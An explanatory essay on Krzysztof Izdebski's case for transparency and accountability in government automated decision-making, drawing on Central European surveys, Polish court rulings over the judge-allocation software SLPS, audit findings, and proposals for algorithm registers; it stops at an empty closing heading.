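# Krzysztof Izdebski's case for transparent and accountable automated decision-making in government

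## The argument and the surveys behind it

Krzysztof Izdebski is a Polish lawyer who specialises in the public's right to obtain information from the state. He argues that software which helps a government make decisions about its citizens must be as open to scrutiny as the officials who use it. He began working on the subject as policy director of the ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish transparency organisation later renamed Moje Państwo, and continued at the Stefan Batory Foundation, which supports democracy and civil society in Poland.

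Izdebski makes the argument in articles he wrote alone, including ones from 2019, 2022 and 2023. Most of the facts behind it come from three joint surveys of government software in Central and Eastern Europe. The first, *alGOVrithms* (Škop, Merényi and colleagues, 2019), covered Czechia, Georgia, Hungary, Poland, Serbia and Slovakia. Izdebski was one of the six researchers who wrote it, and ePaństwo published it.

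### Terms, and the Polish right to information

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make a decision or to help an official make one. Izdebski (2019) uses this broad definition in *AI was supposed to help this city recruit staff for local kindergartens*, an opinion article for Apolitical, a website for public servants. The breadth matters because an official still signs the decision in many of the systems he discusses.

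In *The Digital Battlefield for Democratic Principles*, an essay for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, Izdebski (2023) described how automated decision-making software works. It collects facts about a person, such as income, job status, number of dependants and health, from public databases. It then weights each fact and calculates whether the person should get, say, pandemic relief. The software need not be artificial intelligence. Simple programs apply fixed criteria, while in machine-learning systems the criteria change as the system finds patterns in data.

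Someone who wants to check such a program can ask for an algorithm description, which explains the program's steps in words or diagrams, or for the source code, which is the text of the program itself. Suppose a city ranks children for nursery places and gives twenty points for two working parents and ten for a sibling already at the nursery. The description would include those numbers, and a parent could argue that they are unfair. If a programmer had counted the sibling points twice by mistake, the description would still look correct, but an expert with the code could find the error.

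Article 61 of the Polish Constitution gives citizens the right to obtain information on the activities of public authorities and people who perform public functions. The Act of 6 September 2001 on access to public information puts this right into practice and extends it to non-citizens. The Act covers any information on public matters, and applicants need not explain why they want it. Officials may refuse a request in order to protect classified information, privacy or business secrets.

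When Izdebski began writing about whether a program counts as information on public matters, the question was unsettled. IDFI, the Georgian partner in the first survey, reported in its summary, *alGOVrithms* (2019), that the Polish Minister of Justice had refused to give ePaństwo the algorithm of the system that draws judges for court cases, saying it was technical information. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected that view in 2021.

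### From secret software to unaccountable officials

Izdebski starts from the public's right to know the rules that the state applies. If a clerk ranked the nursery children by hand from a written instruction, a parent could ask to see the instruction. Authorities now put some of these instructions into software, but the rules still decide the same things about the same people, so Izdebski thinks the public's claim to know them should be just as strong. In 2023 he found support in the Polish court's description of the algorithm that draws judges for cases as the "expression" of an official procedure.

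Izdebski wrote in the Apolitical article that often only the companies that build the tools fully understand them, and that no outside auditor checks whether the tools are fair and accurate. Officials who use the software to perform public tasks do not know how it works. This differs from ordinary official secrecy, in which the office knows the rule and withholds it, because here the office may have nothing to disclose.

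In *Automated (Un)accountability*, an article for the Central European journal Visegrad Insight, Izdebski (2022) complained that officials use automated systems as an excuse to avoid responsibility. His first examples were systems that enrol children in kindergartens, choose judges or check how people sort their rubbish. He compared the officials to Carol Beer, the clerk in the British television comedy *Little Britain* who taps at a keyboard and announces, "Computer says no." Writing three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he added that people accused of war crimes might reduce their responsibility by blaming the equipment.

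From this Izdebski concludes that the tools must meet the standards of transparency and accountability that already bind public authorities. In his 2023 essay he adds another reason, which he calls false objectivity. People expect a computer to be neutral, so an authority can use one to make its own choice look neutral. His clearest case is North Macedonia, where courts had used a system to assign cases since 2010. After several scandals, a 2017 audit showed that the authorities had hand-picked judges in hundreds of cases important to the government, under the guise of a computer draw.

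He also describes harm that can occur without any official intending it. The Austrian employment service used an algorithm to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and it gave women lower scores than men who were otherwise the same. A woman who received such a score could hardly have found out why from her own file.

A lawyer for the state might reply that the office issuing a decision is still responsible for it, whatever tool the official used. The applicant appeals against the office's decision, and the office cannot defend itself by blaming the software's supplier. On this view, secrecy about the software may be bad administration, but it does not make the office less accountable.

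This is largely right as an account of the law, and Izdebski's own wording mostly allows for it. He writes of an "excuse" and of authorities who "obscure or deflect responsibility", which presupposes that the responsibility is still theirs. The subtitle of the 2022 article, *How Algorithms Will Take Government Responsibility Away*, is stronger than his argument needs. Secrecy makes it harder for citizens to hold officials to their responsibility, because a person who appeals has to know that something went wrong and be able to show it. IDFI reports that Slovakia's Judiciary Council told the researcher for the first survey that it did not have the source code of its own tool. A council in that position can be fully responsible in law and still be unable to check the program itself.

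Making a person formally responsible for a decision can even work against the citizen. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2019 the researchers thought this protection did not cover most of the systems they had found, either because a human took part or because the algorithm did not directly affect a citizen's situation. In Prague, for example, a municipal police officer was supposed to check every decision from the automatic speed cameras. A human check keeps such a system outside the rule, even if the person doing it knows little about the software.

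The Dutch childcare benefits scandal offers some support to each side. Škop, Vincze and colleagues (2021), in *alGOVrithms 2.0*, the second of the joint surveys, recount that over nine years the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, some over a missing signature, and that the families never understood the reasons for the decisions. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, so political responsibility had survived, though it took nine years to take effect. The researchers also note that nobody explicitly blamed algorithms in the affair. They use it to illustrate what opaque procedures do in an administration that disregards individual needs, and it is a good example of that but weaker evidence about software in particular.

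The argument that secrecy leads to a loss of accountability therefore holds in a modest form. Officials remain responsible when the software is secret, but it is much harder for anyone to hold them to account. The claim that officials deliberately use the computer to avoid responsibility needs proof in each case. There is proof from North Macedonia, where an audit exposed the practice. This supports independent inspection at least as much as it supports publication.

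### The kindergartens of Wrocław

As an everyday example, Izdebski wrote in the Apolitical article that the city of Wrocław, in south-western Poland, had introduced software to organise staff recruitment for its kindergartens. He quoted a parent who had told a local news station that, to get up-to-date information, families had to organise on social networks, compare results, collect errors and report them to the office. The parent said the officials there were "completely unprepared to provide information" and sent families on to other officials who knew no more.

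The word "staff" is almost certainly a mistake. Parents would have little reason to pool the results of a hiring round, and everything else points to the enrolment of children. In the abstract of the 2019 survey, Škop and colleagues mention officials who use algorithms "to recruit children into nurseries". Izdebski wrote in 2022 of systems that enrol children in kindergartens, and in 2023 of one that allocates nursery places in Wrocław. The City of Wrocław's 2018 instructions for logging in to its electronic recruitment system, *Logowanie do elektronicznego systemu rekrutacji*, address "candidates" who are starting at a municipal kindergarten or school. The Polish word *rekrutacja* covers both hiring and school admissions, which probably explains the mistake. The Australian website The Mandarin reprinted the article on 30 July 2019 and repeated the error in its headline.

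The 2019 and 2023 accounts also differ on where the parents were sent. In the 2019 account, officials passed them to other officials, while in the 2023 account, the local authorities referred them back to the company that had developed the system. Both may well have happened, but the 2023 account fits the argument better because it shows a public office sending people to a private supplier with questions about a public decision.

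The example supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Officials in Wrocław could not explain a program they were running, and parents compared results to work out some of what a published description could have told them. Neither account gives the number or cause of the errors, identifies a child who lost a place because of them, or quotes an official who blamed the computer. The surveys later found the same ignorance among officials in one country after another.

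### Three surveys, 2019 to 2023

The researchers coined the word "alGOVrithm" for the systems they were surveying. The 2021 edition defines it as an automated selection or filtering process that authorities use in decision-making and whose output directly or indirectly influences citizens' well-being. *alGOVrithms 3.0* (Škop, Vincze and colleagues, 2023) dropped the reference to selection and filtering. Both definitions are broad enough to cover speed cameras and weather warnings as well as software that looks for tax fraud.

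| Edition | Countries | Coordinator | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Czechia, Georgia, Hungary, Poland, Serbia, Slovakia | ePaństwo Foundation | Research from November 2018 to April 2019 |
| 2021 | Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Poland | Open Data Kosovo | Planning workshop in October 2020, report in March 2021 |
| 2023 | Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, Poland | Open Data Kosovo | Planning workshop in October 2022, report in March 2023 |

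For the third edition, Izdebski represented INPRIS, a Polish institute for law and society. The second and third teams adapted the first team's method, combining desk research, freedom of information requests, and interviews with experts and decision-makers. In 2021 they used a common questionnaire to find out whether authorities used algorithms and how each one worked, what rules governed it, who had built it and on what terms, who could see it, who checked its accuracy, and whether a person could appeal against the result. When some authorities answered late during the pandemic, the researchers gathered information informally. In at least one case they complained to a court about a refusal.

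The first team found automated decision-making in many more areas than public debate in the region suggested: speed control, the assignment of judges, the choice of whom to inspect, social benefits, fraud detection and the preselection of bidders for public contracts. They found no overall government policy on such tools in any of the six countries. Hungary had some general provisions on automated decisions in administrative procedure, and elsewhere the rules covered single systems, such as the assignment of judges in Georgia, Poland and Serbia. No institution in any of the countries had an overview of the tools in use. The team came across only one external audit, which the European Union, as donor, had carried out on Serbia's system for assigning judges.

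Officials who refused the researchers' requests variously said that source code was not public information, that copyright or economic secrecy protected it, or that disclosure would endanger security. Škop and colleagues report that some offices replied only that they used computers for their work, so surely some algorithms were involved. An office that answers this way does not understand the question and is probably not hiding anything, so its reply supports Izdebski's claim about officials' ignorance better than a flat refusal would.

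By 2021, governments had adopted new tools in the pandemic, including home-quarantine apps in Hungary and Poland and a crowd-recognition system in the Polish port of Gdynia. Poland also used an anti-fraud algorithm on its aid to companies that had lost income. Izdebski reported in *Anti-fraud algorithm is silently controlling COVID-19 subsidies in Poland* that the Central Anticorruption Bureau, which had helped create the algorithm, would not reveal any details about it.

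Hungary also adopted an artificial intelligence strategy in May 2020, and Poland adopted a comparable policy in January 2021. ePaństwo took part in the consultation on the Polish policy, and some of its 2019 proposals became commitments. Škop and colleagues welcomed this in the second survey but pointed out that the Polish policy dealt only with artificial intelligence, while most of the tools then in use were simpler. They saw little progress of any kind in Czechia.

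The second survey also shows more plainly that officials very often had to rely on the companies that delivered the tools. In North Macedonia, the researchers warned that contractors had become the point of information about public systems and might become the point of accountability too. Kosovo had a closed-source system called SMIL that assigned court cases to judges. A presiding judge could reassign a case with a written justification, but the researchers found no instance in which anyone had questioned the program's choice. The system may have worked well, or nobody may have been in a position to tell whether it did. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation, writing that people took its functioning for granted.

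The third survey found little progress. There had been no surge of new systems in the two years since the last edition, and the governments of the EU countries in the study seemed to be waiting for the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Poland had promised that in 2023 it would introduce a compulsory self-assessment for authorities planning to use an AI system, and a template for explaining decisions made with its help. Based on interviews and the available data, the researchers judged that this work either had not begun or would be late. The clearest advance was the court victory over Poland's system for randomly assigning judges, but although the ministry had published the description of the algorithm, it was still withholding the source code.

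Škop and colleagues add in the 2023 report that most of the systems they identified improve state control over citizens, and that few directly improve citizens' well-being. They suggest this may be because citizens, academics and civil society organisations have no part in planning the tools. Their summary table only partly supports the finding. Of its thirteen entries, five clearly serve enforcement or surveillance: Polish debt-enforcement software, Hungarian fraud detection, a Hungarian police system nicknamed Robocop, face recognition at Prague airport and Czech parking control. Three are for managing court cases. The rest include weather warnings, a careers service in Kosovo and a system that reduces electricity use in Polish schools. The researchers describe further Hungarian surveillance tools outside the table, so "most" may be true of everything they came across, depending on how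 one counts.

The surveys are least useful for counting tools. Each national researcher decided which institutions to approach and whom to interview. In 2023 the team learned of tools mainly from procurement notices and the promotional material of central and local governments, and it stated that its examples were meant to show trends and were not exhaustive. The 2021 table has twenty-three entries and the 2023 table has thirteen, but the difference does not measure a change in how much software governments use, because North Macedonia had left the project and the researchers had chosen different examples. Only Czechia, Hungary and Poland appear in all three editions. The partners also campaign for openness, and ePaństwo was in court with the Polish justice ministry while the first two surveys were under way.

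The findings about what governments lack are more reliable, because they rest partly on the authorities' own replies. For the 2023 edition, the Polish Minister of Digitalisation said he kept no register or list, "even in working form", of programs that support decisions in public bodies. He did not know whether anyone else recorded the errors or rights violations such programs caused. The Ministry of Justice also said it kept no records of such tools in the courts and prosecutors' offices.

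AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, ran into the same problem. Its *Automating Society Report 2020* found very few Polish cases, the most prominent being the judge-drawing system. Without a register, the researchers could not have known whether Poland had few such systems or many that nobody had listed.

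## The court case over the software that assigns Polish judges

Poland's Ministry of Justice uses a program called the Random Case Allocation System (SLPS, from its Polish initials) to draw a judge for each case in the ordinary courts. The courts began using it in January 2018. Before then, they mostly assigned cases in order of arrival. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* explains that in criminal trials, the court took judges in turn from a list that was open to the parties. If the charge carried 25 years or life in prison, the prosecution or the defence could ask for a draw and attend it. SLPS draws judges for far more cases, but the parties cannot watch the draw because it happens inside a computer.

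Izdebski gave his reasons for suing over the program in *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland*, a case study by the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights lawsuits in Europe and supported this one. He said many judges had long wanted a technical way of allocating cases, but the system arrived when the government "had been trying to undermine judicial independence", and the judges were as unhappy with it as his foundation was. He also called the case "strategic for the larger region" and hoped it would set an example for colleagues in other countries. Neither reason depends on evidence that anyone had rigged a draw. Vink (2021), in *Access to government algorithms in Poland*, puts the fund's grant at EUR 2,889 and adds that some judges complained of receiving disproportionately more cases than others.

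### From the request to the 2021 judgment

ePaństwo asked the ministry for the algorithm on 4 December 2017, while the program was still in testing. The ministry refused, calling it technical information, and the foundation took the matter to the regional administrative court in Warsaw. It argued that the algorithm was public information, and it also relied on the right to a fair trial, since the program determines which judge hears a person's case. The court dismissed the claim in September 2018.

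The Warsaw court's reasoning is clearer in a parallel case involving Watchdog Polska, a group that campaigns for access to information. According to its annual report, *Sprawozdanie merytoryczne Sieci Obywatelskiej Watchdog Polska w 2022 roku*, the group asked for the system's source code on 30 October 2017. It lost in the same court on 11 December 2018 (II SAB/Wa 502/18). The judges held that source code is only a tool and contains no message about public matters. They added that copyright protects it and that disclosure might let an outsider interfere with the draws. They thought specialised bodies such as the Supreme Audit Office, not citizens, should check the administration's software.

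The Supreme Administrative Court took the opposite view of the algorithm on 19 April 2021 (III OSK 836/21), looking at the subject of the information rather than its form. It reasoned that the algorithm sets out the steps by which a particular judge is appointed, and that how a public authority appoints a judge is a public matter even if a program now carries out those steps. The Moje Państwo Foundation, in *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), quotes the court's remark that the technical nature of the information is "due solely to technological progress". Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie, the administrative court in Lublin, later summarized the same reasoning in its judgment *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026). It said that software can replace people in public tasks, which goes far beyond ordinary technical help, so information about how judges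 get their cases is information about how the authorities operate.

Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* quotes the court's observation that the ministry's published regulation on the draw lists the system's principles and criteria but does not explain how the application works. Outsiders therefore needed the algorithm to compare the application with the regulation.

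Mazur also points out that the court did not decide whether the ministry could release the algorithm or in what form, and that it expressly left the source code aside because ePaństwo's case did not concern it. The foundation describes the ruling somewhat more strongly, writing that the ministry "was obliged to disclose the algorithm". The ruling also does not cover every program in a public office. In *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna* (2022), a legal commentary that approves of the ruling, Geburczyk interprets it as applying to algorithms that are strictly related to the functioning of a public authority. It would presumably not cover a program that only checks the spelling of judgments.

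The Polish Ministry of Justice published the algorithm in mid-September 2021, as 46 pages of text and diagrams. A copy of its *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2021), which describes version 1.11, is dated 30 April, eleven days after the judgment. By 17 September the courts were already using version 1.12, and the ministry issued a new description in October.

### How the program draws a judge

The most recent description of the software, the Polish Ministry of Justice's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), is dated 3 November 2025 and covers version 1.18, which went live on 24 June 2025. For every judge, the program keeps a number called the load in each category of case, which measures how much work the judge has drawn compared with colleagues in the same division of the court.

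For each case, the program lists the judges who can take it, leaving out, among others, judges on long leave and judges excluded from that case. It ranks the rest by load and puts the half with the lowest load into a pool, rounding up if the number of judges is odd. The pool normally holds at most four judges. The program then uses a random number to pick the judge from the pool.

The program then works out how much the case should add to that judge's load. The ministry calls this the cost of assigning the case:

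cost = weight of the case × absence factor × (1 ÷ the judge's share)

The absence factor is 252 ÷ (252 − days absent), where 252 is the number of working days in a year. It reaches its maximum of 4 when a judge has missed 189 days. The share is the proportion of a normal caseload that the judge is supposed to take, so each case counts double for a judge on half a caseload. After adding a new case to a judge's load, the program subtracts the lowest load in the group from everyone's load. This keeps the numbers from growing forever and preserves the differences between judges.

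In an example with invented numbers, five judges can take a case of weight 1. Half of five, rounded up, is three, so judges A, B and C form the pool.

| Judge | Load before the draw | In the pool | Load after adding the cost | Load after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | yes | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.40 | yes | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.10 | yes | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| D | 2.00 | no | 2.00 | 1.60 |
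| E | 3.50 | no | 3.50 | 3.10 |

The program shuffles the pool into the order C, B, A and generates the number 7,412. Dividing that by three leaves a remainder of 2. The program adds one and gives the case to the third judge in the shuffled order, A. Judge A works half a caseload and has been absent for 42 days, so the absence factor is 252 ÷ 210 = 1.2 and the case adds 1 × 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 to A's load. The lowest load is now B's 0.40, which the program subtracts from all five. B, C and D will form the pool for the next draw.

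So the system picks at random from the least busy judges. A, B and C each had a one-in-three chance, and D and E had none.

### What an outsider can check

With the description alone, an outsider can follow the arithmetic in the example, compare the rules with the regulation and object to a rule that seems unfair. Jan Żankowski, an engineer whom the Moje Państwo Foundation asked for an opinion, found the 2021 description good enough to write a program from. But he thought the public could fully trust the draw only if the ministry also published the inputs, such as the list of judges and their shares, and used a source of randomness that anyone could look up, such as that day's lottery results or stock prices. Otherwise somebody could alter the program on the ministry's computer, or repeat a draw until it produced the name they wanted.

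Someone who wanted D to get the case in the example could add 1.00 to C's load before the draw, which would lift C above D and put D in the pool. They could also exclude B and C, which would leave three judges and a pool of two, A and D. The program has an "Exclude from the draw" switch for this, and Żankowski asked who controls it. In both cases the program would follow its published rules, so the source code would not reveal the interference. An outsider would need the loads and a log of who had changed them or used the switch. The source code could help detect a different kind of fraud or error, in which the program departs from its description, but only if the inspector knows that the published code is the code on the ministry's machine.

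The code would also show how the program handles a case that only two judges can take, which the description leaves unclear. The program enters the less busy judge in the pool more than once. On one reading of the 2025 rules, the pool then contains two entries for that judge and one for the other. On another, it contains only the two entries for the less busy judge, who is then certain to get the case. The ministry presumably means the first.

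The rules have also changed since the judgment. According to the April 2021 description, the program entered the first of two judges in the pool twice. Version 1.18 can enter that judge up to eight times, depending on the two judges' shares. Courts can now mark a judge as building up a caseload. If such a judge is among the two least busy, the program gives them three of the four places in the pool, a 75% chance of getting the case. Anyone who used the 2021 description to work out the odds in a late 2025 draw could get them badly wrong.

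### What the auditors found

The Warsaw judges had wanted specialised bodies to do the checking, and Poland's Supreme Audit Office, Najwyższa Izba Kontroli, did so. Its report, *Realizacja projektów informatycznych mających na celu usprawnienie wymiaru sprawiedliwości*, examined SLPS and three other court IT projects from 2016 to April 2020. It found the most irregularities in SLPS. The first team, under a deputy minister, stopped work in April 2017 after producing a one-page note on the system's main assumptions and costs. The minister formally approved the project in November 2018, ten months after the courts had started using the program. The system ran for almost a year and a half before it had full security tests.

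Several errors affected the loads. In spring 2018 the program miscalculated the absence factor and understated the load from every case by 10 to 15 per cent. For about seven weeks that autumn, it could count a case that a judge took over as a substitute as several dozen cases, or even more than a hundred, and then pass over that judge until colleagues had drawn as many. Some court staff also mistakenly used the exclusion switch to stop new cases going to a judge, when they should have set the judge's share to zero. In February 2019 the ministry recalculated the loads centrally, which corrected some errors and caused others. That July it gave the courts an Excel spreadsheet so that they could recalculate the loads by hand.

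When the audit ended, some loads were still wrong and the ministry did not know how many. It had also not fully introduced functions to make the draw transparent and to record who did what in the system. Najwyższa Izba Kontroli considered these functions necessary to protect the draw from deliberate interference and users' mistakes.

This partly supports the Warsaw court. The auditors found faults that a published description could not have revealed, because the description gives the correct formula and the program was using a wrong one. But their report came long after thousands of judges had begun working with the system, and an auditor cannot reconstruct changes that the system did not record. The errors they dated were faults in calculation and use, and none was proven to be deliberate manipulation of a draw.

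In the third survey, Škop and colleagues conceded that nobody had reported problems with the draws in the previous two years. This is decent evidence that the worst calculation errors were gone, since judges notice when they get too many cases and had complained before. It is much weaker evidence against manipulation, because a single case steered to a chosen judge would look like any other draw to people who could not see the loads and the log.

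### The judgment on the source code

Watchdog Polska appealed after losing its own case and won in the Supreme Administrative Court on 26 May 2022 (III OSK 1189/21), more than four and a half years after making its request. The court applied the reasoning it had used for the algorithm to the source code. In its annual report, Watchdog Polska wrote that specialists should be able to use the code to check the draws for manipulation. It also mentioned suspicions that arose when the system repeatedly drew the same judge for cases involving Krystyna Pawłowicz, a member of parliament who later became a Constitutional Tribunal judge.

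Even with the code, those suspicions would be hard to confirm or rule out. In a division where four judges can take a case, the software draws from a pool of two, so each judge in the pool has a 50% chance of being selected. Drawing the same judge repeatedly might be unremarkable or very unlikely, depending on the judges' workloads on each of those days.

Watchdog Polska won the case, but the ministry again refused to release the code, this time for a new reason. It could do so because Watchdog Polska had complained of a failure to act. In such a case, the court decides whether the office has dealt with the request as the Act requires, and the office can comply by either releasing the information or formally refusing to. The applicant then has to challenge the refusal in new proceedings. That year, Watchdog Polska had told the UN Human Rights Council that one request can lead to several court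 cases in a row, and that the information is out of date by the time the applicant wins.

The ministry was still withholding the code at the time of the third survey in March 2023. It has continued to update its description of the algorithm, but the November 2025 edition, which has 44 pages of rules and diagrams, does not include the code.

### A defendant asks about his own case

Also in November 2025, a former defendant in a criminal case asked the president of the regional court in Zamość how SLPS had chosen the judge for his appeal. He requested the numbers an outsider would need to repeat the calculation in the example above: the judge's share, days of absence and load before the draw, the cost of the case, the pool and the judge's position in it. He also asked for details identifying the court staff who had operated the system. The president replied two days later that a request about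 one's own case did not concern public information.

On 3 February 2026, Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie dismissed the man's complaint but agreed with him that reports from SLPS and the values it uses are in principle public information, because they form an integral part of the draw even though they are not source code. This position goes further than the 2021 judgment, which concerned only the algorithm, and it covers the data that Żankowski had wanted the ministry to publish. Moje Państwo had also gone back to court for a report on all the draws, and that case was pending before the Supreme Administrative Court in September 2021.

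The judges refused the defendant's request because, they reasoned, the Act serves public scrutiny of the state and he was gathering material for a private dispute. They said that, as a party, he could look for the report on the draw in the case file and ask for a judge to be removed. They called his attempt to get more through the Act bad faith. The ruling followed a long line of earlier judgments, which the court cited, against using the Act in one's own case.

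The result is still awkward because, on the court's reasoning, a journalist with no stake in the case would have had a better claim to the data than the man whose appeal the judge was to hear. Applicants need not give reasons, yet the judges inferred his purpose from the case number and counted it against him. They also assumed that checking the draw in one case could add nothing to public scrutiny, although a wrong load in one draw may affect other cases in the same division. The file may well give him part of what he asked for, since the full report on a draw includes the judges' loads beforehand, but the court did not establish whether it would also identify the staff who had operated the system.

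## What governments should publish

Watchdog Polska had to sue for the source code of SLPS and still did not get it. In the third survey, Škop and colleagues propose that authorities publish such information without waiting for a request. The first layer would be a plain notice about each system, and the second would be the algorithm and its source code.

### The notice and the code

The notice could appear on the website of the office that runs the system. It would cover which data the program uses, how it combines them, who made it, who is responsible for its operation, and how people can complain about the result. For the invented program that ranks children for nursery places, half a page would be enough for most parents. The notice would also make it harder for officials to blame the computer, as Izdebski accused them of doing in 2022, because it would identify who has to answer for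 the system.

The second layer lets an expert check whether the notice is true. Škop and colleagues add that public systems should in principle use open-source code, which anyone may read, change and reuse. This demands more than publication, because a city could post its nursery program online for inspection and still forbid other cities to copy it. A parent who suspects an error only needs someone to be able to read the code. The right to reuse it matters mainly to other public bodies, and to the city itself if it wants to change supplier.

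The researchers want a Polish law requiring authorities to make descriptions available and publish source code, with exceptions only in strictly defined cases, such as security or "narrowly defined business confidentiality". Each national researcher drafted the chapter on their own country, so the Polish recommendations are probably largely Izdebski's work, though all four authors signed the report.

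The two court victories over SLPS did not create a general duty of this kind. When Poland implemented the EU's Open Data Directive, it allowed but did not require public bodies to release source code for reuse. In 2023 the researchers found no concrete bill that would go further.

### Contracts with suppliers

A government office's contract with a software company usually determines whether the office may publish the source code. In 2019, Škop and colleagues therefore recommended transparency clauses in these contracts, along with open access to the source code.

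The third survey gives several examples of what happens without such clauses. A school in the Polish town of Zduńska Wola was testing a system that analyses its electricity use and may recommend different lesson times, but a company owns the algorithm and the town cannot see it. In Hungary, the state was building a central database for images from more than 35,000 cameras. It had not bought the source code in 2015, so only one company could develop the database further. The Hungarian tax authority bought fraud-detection software without an open tender because of the supplier's exclusive rights, and stressed in its procurement notice the huge cost of switching to another system. In both Hungarian cases, the state lost bargaining power as well as openness because it lacked these rights.

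Izdebski (2020), in *Preventing the potential discriminatory effects of the use of artificial intelligence*, a policy brief for the Council of Europe, suggested that cities could use the tender notice to require open source. He also offered a weaker alternative, access to the code "if not among the wide public at least among external experts". A company that refuses to publish its code might agree to this. But an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be able to report an error without being able to show anyone the faulty lines, so the public would have to trust the expert instead of the office.

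*Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's website about AI policy, warns that a push for transparency could also discourage companies from bidding for public contracts. The risk is probably small when a city commissions a program for its own nurseries, since the program has few other buyers. It is greater with ready-made products, because a supplier with many other customers has little reason to open its code for one of them. The Hungarian researcher found that public bodies had begun buying fraud-detection packages that companies also sell to banks. In 2021 Škop and colleagues recommended national standards for procuring algorithms, which would at least spare each town from negotiating alone.

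### Registers

Notices and published code are of little use to people who do not know a system exists. They could find out from an algorithm register, a public list of the systems authorities use. The two Polish ministries that the researchers asked in 2023 had no such list, and Škop and colleagues concluded that nobody could systematically assess the problems these systems caused.

Even so, they did not recommend a register everywhere. For Hungary, they proposed a public central government database of every system that makes automated decisions or profiles people. Hungary already had a catalogue of the state's software, but with a few exceptions only public bodies could consult it, so much of the work might be opening that catalogue to the public. For Kosovo, they proposed a public AI register to document the decisions made while developing and introducing an algorithm, which would make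 it more a record of each project than a list of systems. They wanted Kosovo to include AI in its national digital strategy first.

Under the Polish recommendations, public institutions, including courts and prosecutors' offices, should announce well in advance which automated systems they plan to build or buy, and for what purpose. This would give people time to object before the state spends the money. The recommendations do not include a register of such systems, although the Polish chapter criticizes the lack of one. Over the years, the announcements would form a rough list of new systems, but it would be scattered across many websites and omit systems already in use.

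Izdebski's texts from this period are similar. His 2019 article for Apolitical recommends new policies, impact assessments, independent control and legal protection, but not a register. In the 2020 brief he reproduces a list from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, under which agencies would tell the public about their existing and proposed systems before acquiring them. His own seven recommendations to cities do not include this. The 2021 call for the public sector to disclose its algorithms proactively appeared in a statement by Moje Państwo. A national register would fit Izdebski's argument well, but in these texts he emphasises contracts and access to the code more.

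### What 5,480 public bodies disclosed

In the summer of 2025, Watchdog Polska tried to find out what a Polish register might contain. It sent freedom of information requests to 5,480 institutions, including every municipality, ministry and ordinary court below the Supreme Court, asking which AI systems they used and whether they had rules for staff who used tools such as ChatGPT. According to the group's report, *Kto, do czego i jak korzysta z AI?* (Zemełka, 2026), 4,042 institutions (74 per cent) replied. Of these, 9 per cent, or roughly 360, reported using AI. The share was 8 per cent among municipalities, 20 per cent among central bodies and 34 per cent among cities with county status.

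The true figure is almost certainly higher. Zemełka cites a survey by the state research institute NASK in which 46 per cent of officials had used generative AI at work in the previous six months. Three municipalities told Watchdog Polska that they used no AI, then within days or weeks sent it formal refusals that cited invented legal provisions and contained unfilled placeholders, such as one for the name of the municipality. Of the 71 hospitals and clinics that replied, 66 denied using AI, although AI software has helped read medical scans for years. Other offices over-reported, listing any program they could think of, including text recognition for scanned documents.

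Response rates were lowest among some of the offices whose decisions can do the most harm. Only one of 14 provincial tax offices answered, and none of nine centres for foreigners did. One centre deleted the message unread. Zemełka concedes that the survey found no potentially dangerous system that the group did not already know about.

One of the known systems belongs to ZUS, which pays Polish social insurance benefits. Its software scores every sick note issued by a doctor for the probability that something is wrong with it. Doctors who check sick notes can see the score, and ZUS says a chief medical examiner always decides which notes to investigate. ZUS mentioned the tool in its first reply but left it out when Watchdog Polska asked for details of its AI systems. It answered some of the questions only after the group asked about that tool specifically. ZUS maintains that the tool is not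 AI under the EU's AI Act.

This is a serious problem for any register that covers only AI. In its May opinion on the government's draft AI policy, Watchdog Polska (2026) asked for a central public register showing which body uses AI, in what area and for what purpose. Authorities would have to register each use of AI before applying it in a matter concerning citizens. If the system could affect someone's legal position, failure to register it would count as at least a significant procedural defect.

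The sanction would give offices a reason to comply, which a voluntary list does not. It would need limits, since a family should not lose a benefit because an official forgot to fill in a form. But ZUS could still leave its tool off the register by repeating that it is not AI. Zemełka, giving his own view and not the group's official position, has a better answer: offices should disclose analytical and predictive systems whether or not they consider them AI. Izdebski's broad definition of automated decision-making has the same advantage and also covers programs with fixed rules.

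### The Dutch register and the EU database

The Netherlands built a national register of algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal. According to the website AI Equilibrium, it listed 1,245 algorithms from 289 government organisations in December 2025. So a government can get hundreds of public bodies to describe their software in one place, though the total doesn't show how many systems are missing or whether the entries are any good.

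Experience elsewhere gives reason for caution on the second point. María Paz Hermosilla, who directs a public innovation laboratory in Chile, counts only about 80 active registers of public algorithms in the world. *Government automated-decision-making* reports this figure and adds that most of the registers give little information and do not help readers assess how well a system performs. Keeping entries accurate also costs money every year. A fair test of a register would be to pick entries at random and check whether a stranger could learn from them what the 2023 notice would contain: the data, the method, the maker, the responsible office and how to complain.

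The EU is setting up its own database. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 49 will require public authorities to register before they use most of these systems, such as those that assess benefit claims or decide on school admissions. The supplier describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. The authority adds its contact details and a summary of its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, as well as a summary of its data protection assessment where the law requires that assessment. If the supplier has not registered the system, the authority is not allowed to use it.

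An entry will therefore cover much of the first layer of disclosure, but not the source code, and the Act does not require the entry to explain how to complain. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. SLPS, the program that Izdebski's foundation went to court over, would not appear at all, because it follows fixed rules and is not AI as the Act defines it. Poland would need its own register, with a wider definition, to list it.

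### Grounds for secrecy

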